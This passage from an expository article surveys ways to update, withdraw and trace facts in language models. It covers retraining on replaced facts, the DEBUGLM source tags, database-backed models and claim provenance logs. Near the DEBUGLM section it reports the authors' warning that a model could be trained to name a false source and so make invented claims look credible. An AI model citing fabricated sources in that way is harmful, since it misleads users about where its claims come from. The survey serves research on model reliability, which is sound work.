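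*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* notes that an edit also doesn't carry over to facts that depend on the edited one. Doyle's system links the claim about the wrench to the bracket bolt's torque, so the two change together. A model's weights have no such link, so after an edit the model might give the new torque for a bolt and still recommend a wrench that suits the old one. Tian and Rizoiu's models showed a similar mismatch in the capitals game after further training on true statements.

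Developers can also update a fact by training the model on new text. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested how completely this replaces the old fact. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease, and wrote ten training sentences for each. They trained eight open-weight models on these sentences until the models had learned the facts. Then they replaced the answer in every sentence with a new one and continued training.

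When asked for the answer, the models gave the new one and almost never the old one, but when asked whether a particular answer was right, they often answered yes for both. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to the new text, which didn't rule out the old answer. Some of these double answers may be reasonable, because a disease can have two cures, but accepting both would be a clear mistake for a bolt with only one correct torque.

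They looked for the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 by asking whether a song had held a certain position on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly music chart, in a certain week. The models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that position a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten. This could be ordinary confusion about dates, since both the right and wrong songs held the position at some point. But it suggests that large commercial models also have trouble separating an old fact from its replacement.

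Other results from the same study show why asking a model for a fact isn't enough to test whether the fact has been removed. The models learned to recognise right answers before they could produce them. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, the models soon could no longer produce the original answers but still recognised many of them. A developer who asked an updated model for the bolt's torque might therefore conclude that the figure of 85 was gone, even though the model might still answer yes to an engineer who asked "It's 85, isn't it?"

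One remedy is to add training sentences that deny the old fact. *Negation Neglect* suggests that this works if the denial is in the same sentence as the claim. But a developer can't honestly write "the flange bolt does not take 85" without first finding out that the figure is wrong. Before then, the developer could honestly write "Nobody checked this figure," but that is closer to the separate warnings that models in the paper's experiments mostly ignored.

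### Training a model to name its source

The methods so far try to repair a model that has no record of its sources. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, instead build a record into the weights during training. They give each dataset its own tag, a special token that the model can produce like a word. The model trains on every example in its ordinary form, and also in a second form with a debugging token before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. The total loss is

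$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{debug}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the tags matter. In normal use the model just answers. When a developer adds the debugging token, it answers and then names a dataset.

The model also learns to refuse questions from a particular dataset. Some training examples put a dataset's tag before the question, and the model learns to refuse if the example belongs to that dataset and to answer normally otherwise. A developer who later finds that a dataset is bad can put its tag before every question, without changing the weights. Unlike Penman's Goggles, this method lets the developer tag all the datasets before judging them.

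Mo and colleagues tested this on two models with 8 billion weights, using five datasets that covered invented authors, medical advice, common misconceptions, unsafe requests and hazardous science. For comparison, they trained a separate small model to guess the dataset from the answer alone.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right dataset named by the model | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Right dataset named by the separate classifier | 98.0% | 98.6% |
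| General knowledge score of the original model | 58.6% | 70.1% |
| General knowledge score with tags | 52.1% | 68.7% |

The refusals were also very accurate. The models refused nearly all questions from the chosen dataset and almost none from the others.

These results don't show that the models remember where they learned particular facts. The datasets cover such different subjects that a model could identify the right one from the topic of the question. The test questions were also not in the training data, so a model that tagged a new medical question correctly had often recognised the kind of question rather than recalled where it learned the answer. When the researchers changed two datasets to multiple choice, the models still identified the right source from a question and a one-letter answer, while methods that saw only the letter failed. This rules out guessing from the style of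 the answer, but the models could still have guessed from the question.

A harder test would use two handbooks that cover the same bolts. Mo and colleagues came closest with questions that needed information from two sources. They asked each question ten times and counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once. By this generous standard, the models succeeded more than 99 percent of the time, although they answered only 30 and 21 percent of the questions correctly. The researchers leave open whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources.

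Refusing by source also does less than Doyle's system. If both the handbook and a bench test support 85, the model should keep giving that figure after the developer blocks the handbook. But it learned to refuse from examples that each had one source, so it was never trained to check for other support. The blocked fact also remains in the weights, and anyone who can run the model without the tag can still get it.

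General knowledge scores fell by 6.5 points for Llama and 1.4 for Qwen. Some of this drop may come from the extra training rather than the tags, because the comparison was with the original models. With the debugging token, Llama took 1.46 seconds per answer instead of 0.95. A developer has to add the tags during training, so the method can't help with a model that already exists. Mo and colleagues warn that someone could train a model to name a false source, which would make invented claims look credible.

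### Keeping facts outside the model

If facts are stored in a database instead of a model's weights, a developer can withdraw a fact by deleting its entry. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to work this way. They first had another language model mark the facts in about three billion tokens of Wikipedia text, which produced a database of 54.6 million entries. One entry gives Napoleon's date of birth as August 15, 1769. In the training text, a lookup for "Napoleon, Birth Date" appears just before that date.

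The models trained on this text with one change to the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for the tokens that the database returns and 1 for nearly all the others. The model is trained to query the database for Napoleon's birth date but not to produce the date itself. One of the *Negation Neglect* experiments also left a claim out of the loss, with a similar result.

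On TOFU, Zhao and colleagues removed the chosen authors by deleting their entries, without further training. The statistical test no longer distinguished the model from one trained without those authors, and the model answered other questions as well as before.

The database also made small models more accurate. The table gives results for models with 382 million weights. One test measures how many statements in the biographies they write are correct, and in the other they complete short factual sentences.

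| | Biographies | Short facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Model with its database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| The same model without its database | 12.8% | 38.5% |

The last row shows that the separation is incomplete. Without the database, the model did almost as well on biographies as the ordinary model and still completed more than a third of the short facts. Some of those answers may be good guesses, but Zhao and colleagues accept that some facts remain in the weights. The model may therefore still give a fact after its entry is deleted.

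The method also requires marking up the whole training text in advance, and the model must produce extra tokens for each lookup. The method covers only facts that fit the form of the Napoleon entry, and a lookup can return the wrong entry because the system accepts approximate matches. The researchers tested it only on models far smaller than commercial ones.

A more common design gives an ordinary model documents from a search engine, and the system could check each document against a list of retractions before using it. Such lists exist for scientific papers, and the researchers who collected claims from retracted papers used one, Retraction Watch's database, to find the papers. A check like this takes effect as soon as the list changes, but it only keeps the paper out of the prompt. If the model learned the paper's claims in training, it may still repeat them from memory. Most other sources,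 including handbooks of torque values, have no comparable list.

Other systems store what an assistant has said or learned and attach a source to each claim. *Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) describes one built around Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The system labels each claim as coming from the model's training, a retrieved document, an inference or the user, and the label limits how firmly it states the claim. A separate log records every change, and the system reports having made a mistake only if the log contains a matching correction.

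When a user corrects a stored claim, the system accepts the correction if its confidence in the claim is below 0.75 or its document store supports the correction. In tests on 60 facts, it accepted 44 percent of true corrections and 15 percent of false ones. The system failed several other tests, including one of whether source labels improved how it expressed confidence. Keeping the records took almost no time, but one way of estimating confidence required eight extra answers for each new fact.

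Under the correction rule, the system stores an accepted correction with a confidence of 0.85, so if one user persuades it to accept a false torque value, a later user can't correct that value without support from the document store. Cochinescu's system also can't tell which facts came from the handbook and which came from the prank post, because everything from training has the same label.

Neither Cochinescu's labels nor Zhao and colleagues' database entries identify the document behind a claim, but a developer could add a list of supporting documents to each entry. When the publisher withdraws the handbook, a program would remove it from every list and delete any entry whose list was then empty. The program should do this rather than the language model, because Park and colleagues found that models often drop conclusions that still have other support.

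If each of the 54.6 million entries listed ten documents, each identified by an eight-byte number, the lists would need about 4.4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. Gärdenfors's objection about the resources required is therefore weak when applied to storage, but somebody would still have to extract the facts and match them to documents.

The lists would also have to show when one document copied another. If a catalogue took its figure from the handbook, its entry should depend on the handbook, just as in Doyle's system the claim about the wrench depends on the bracket bolt's torque. The program could then remove both at once, provided someone had recorded the copying.
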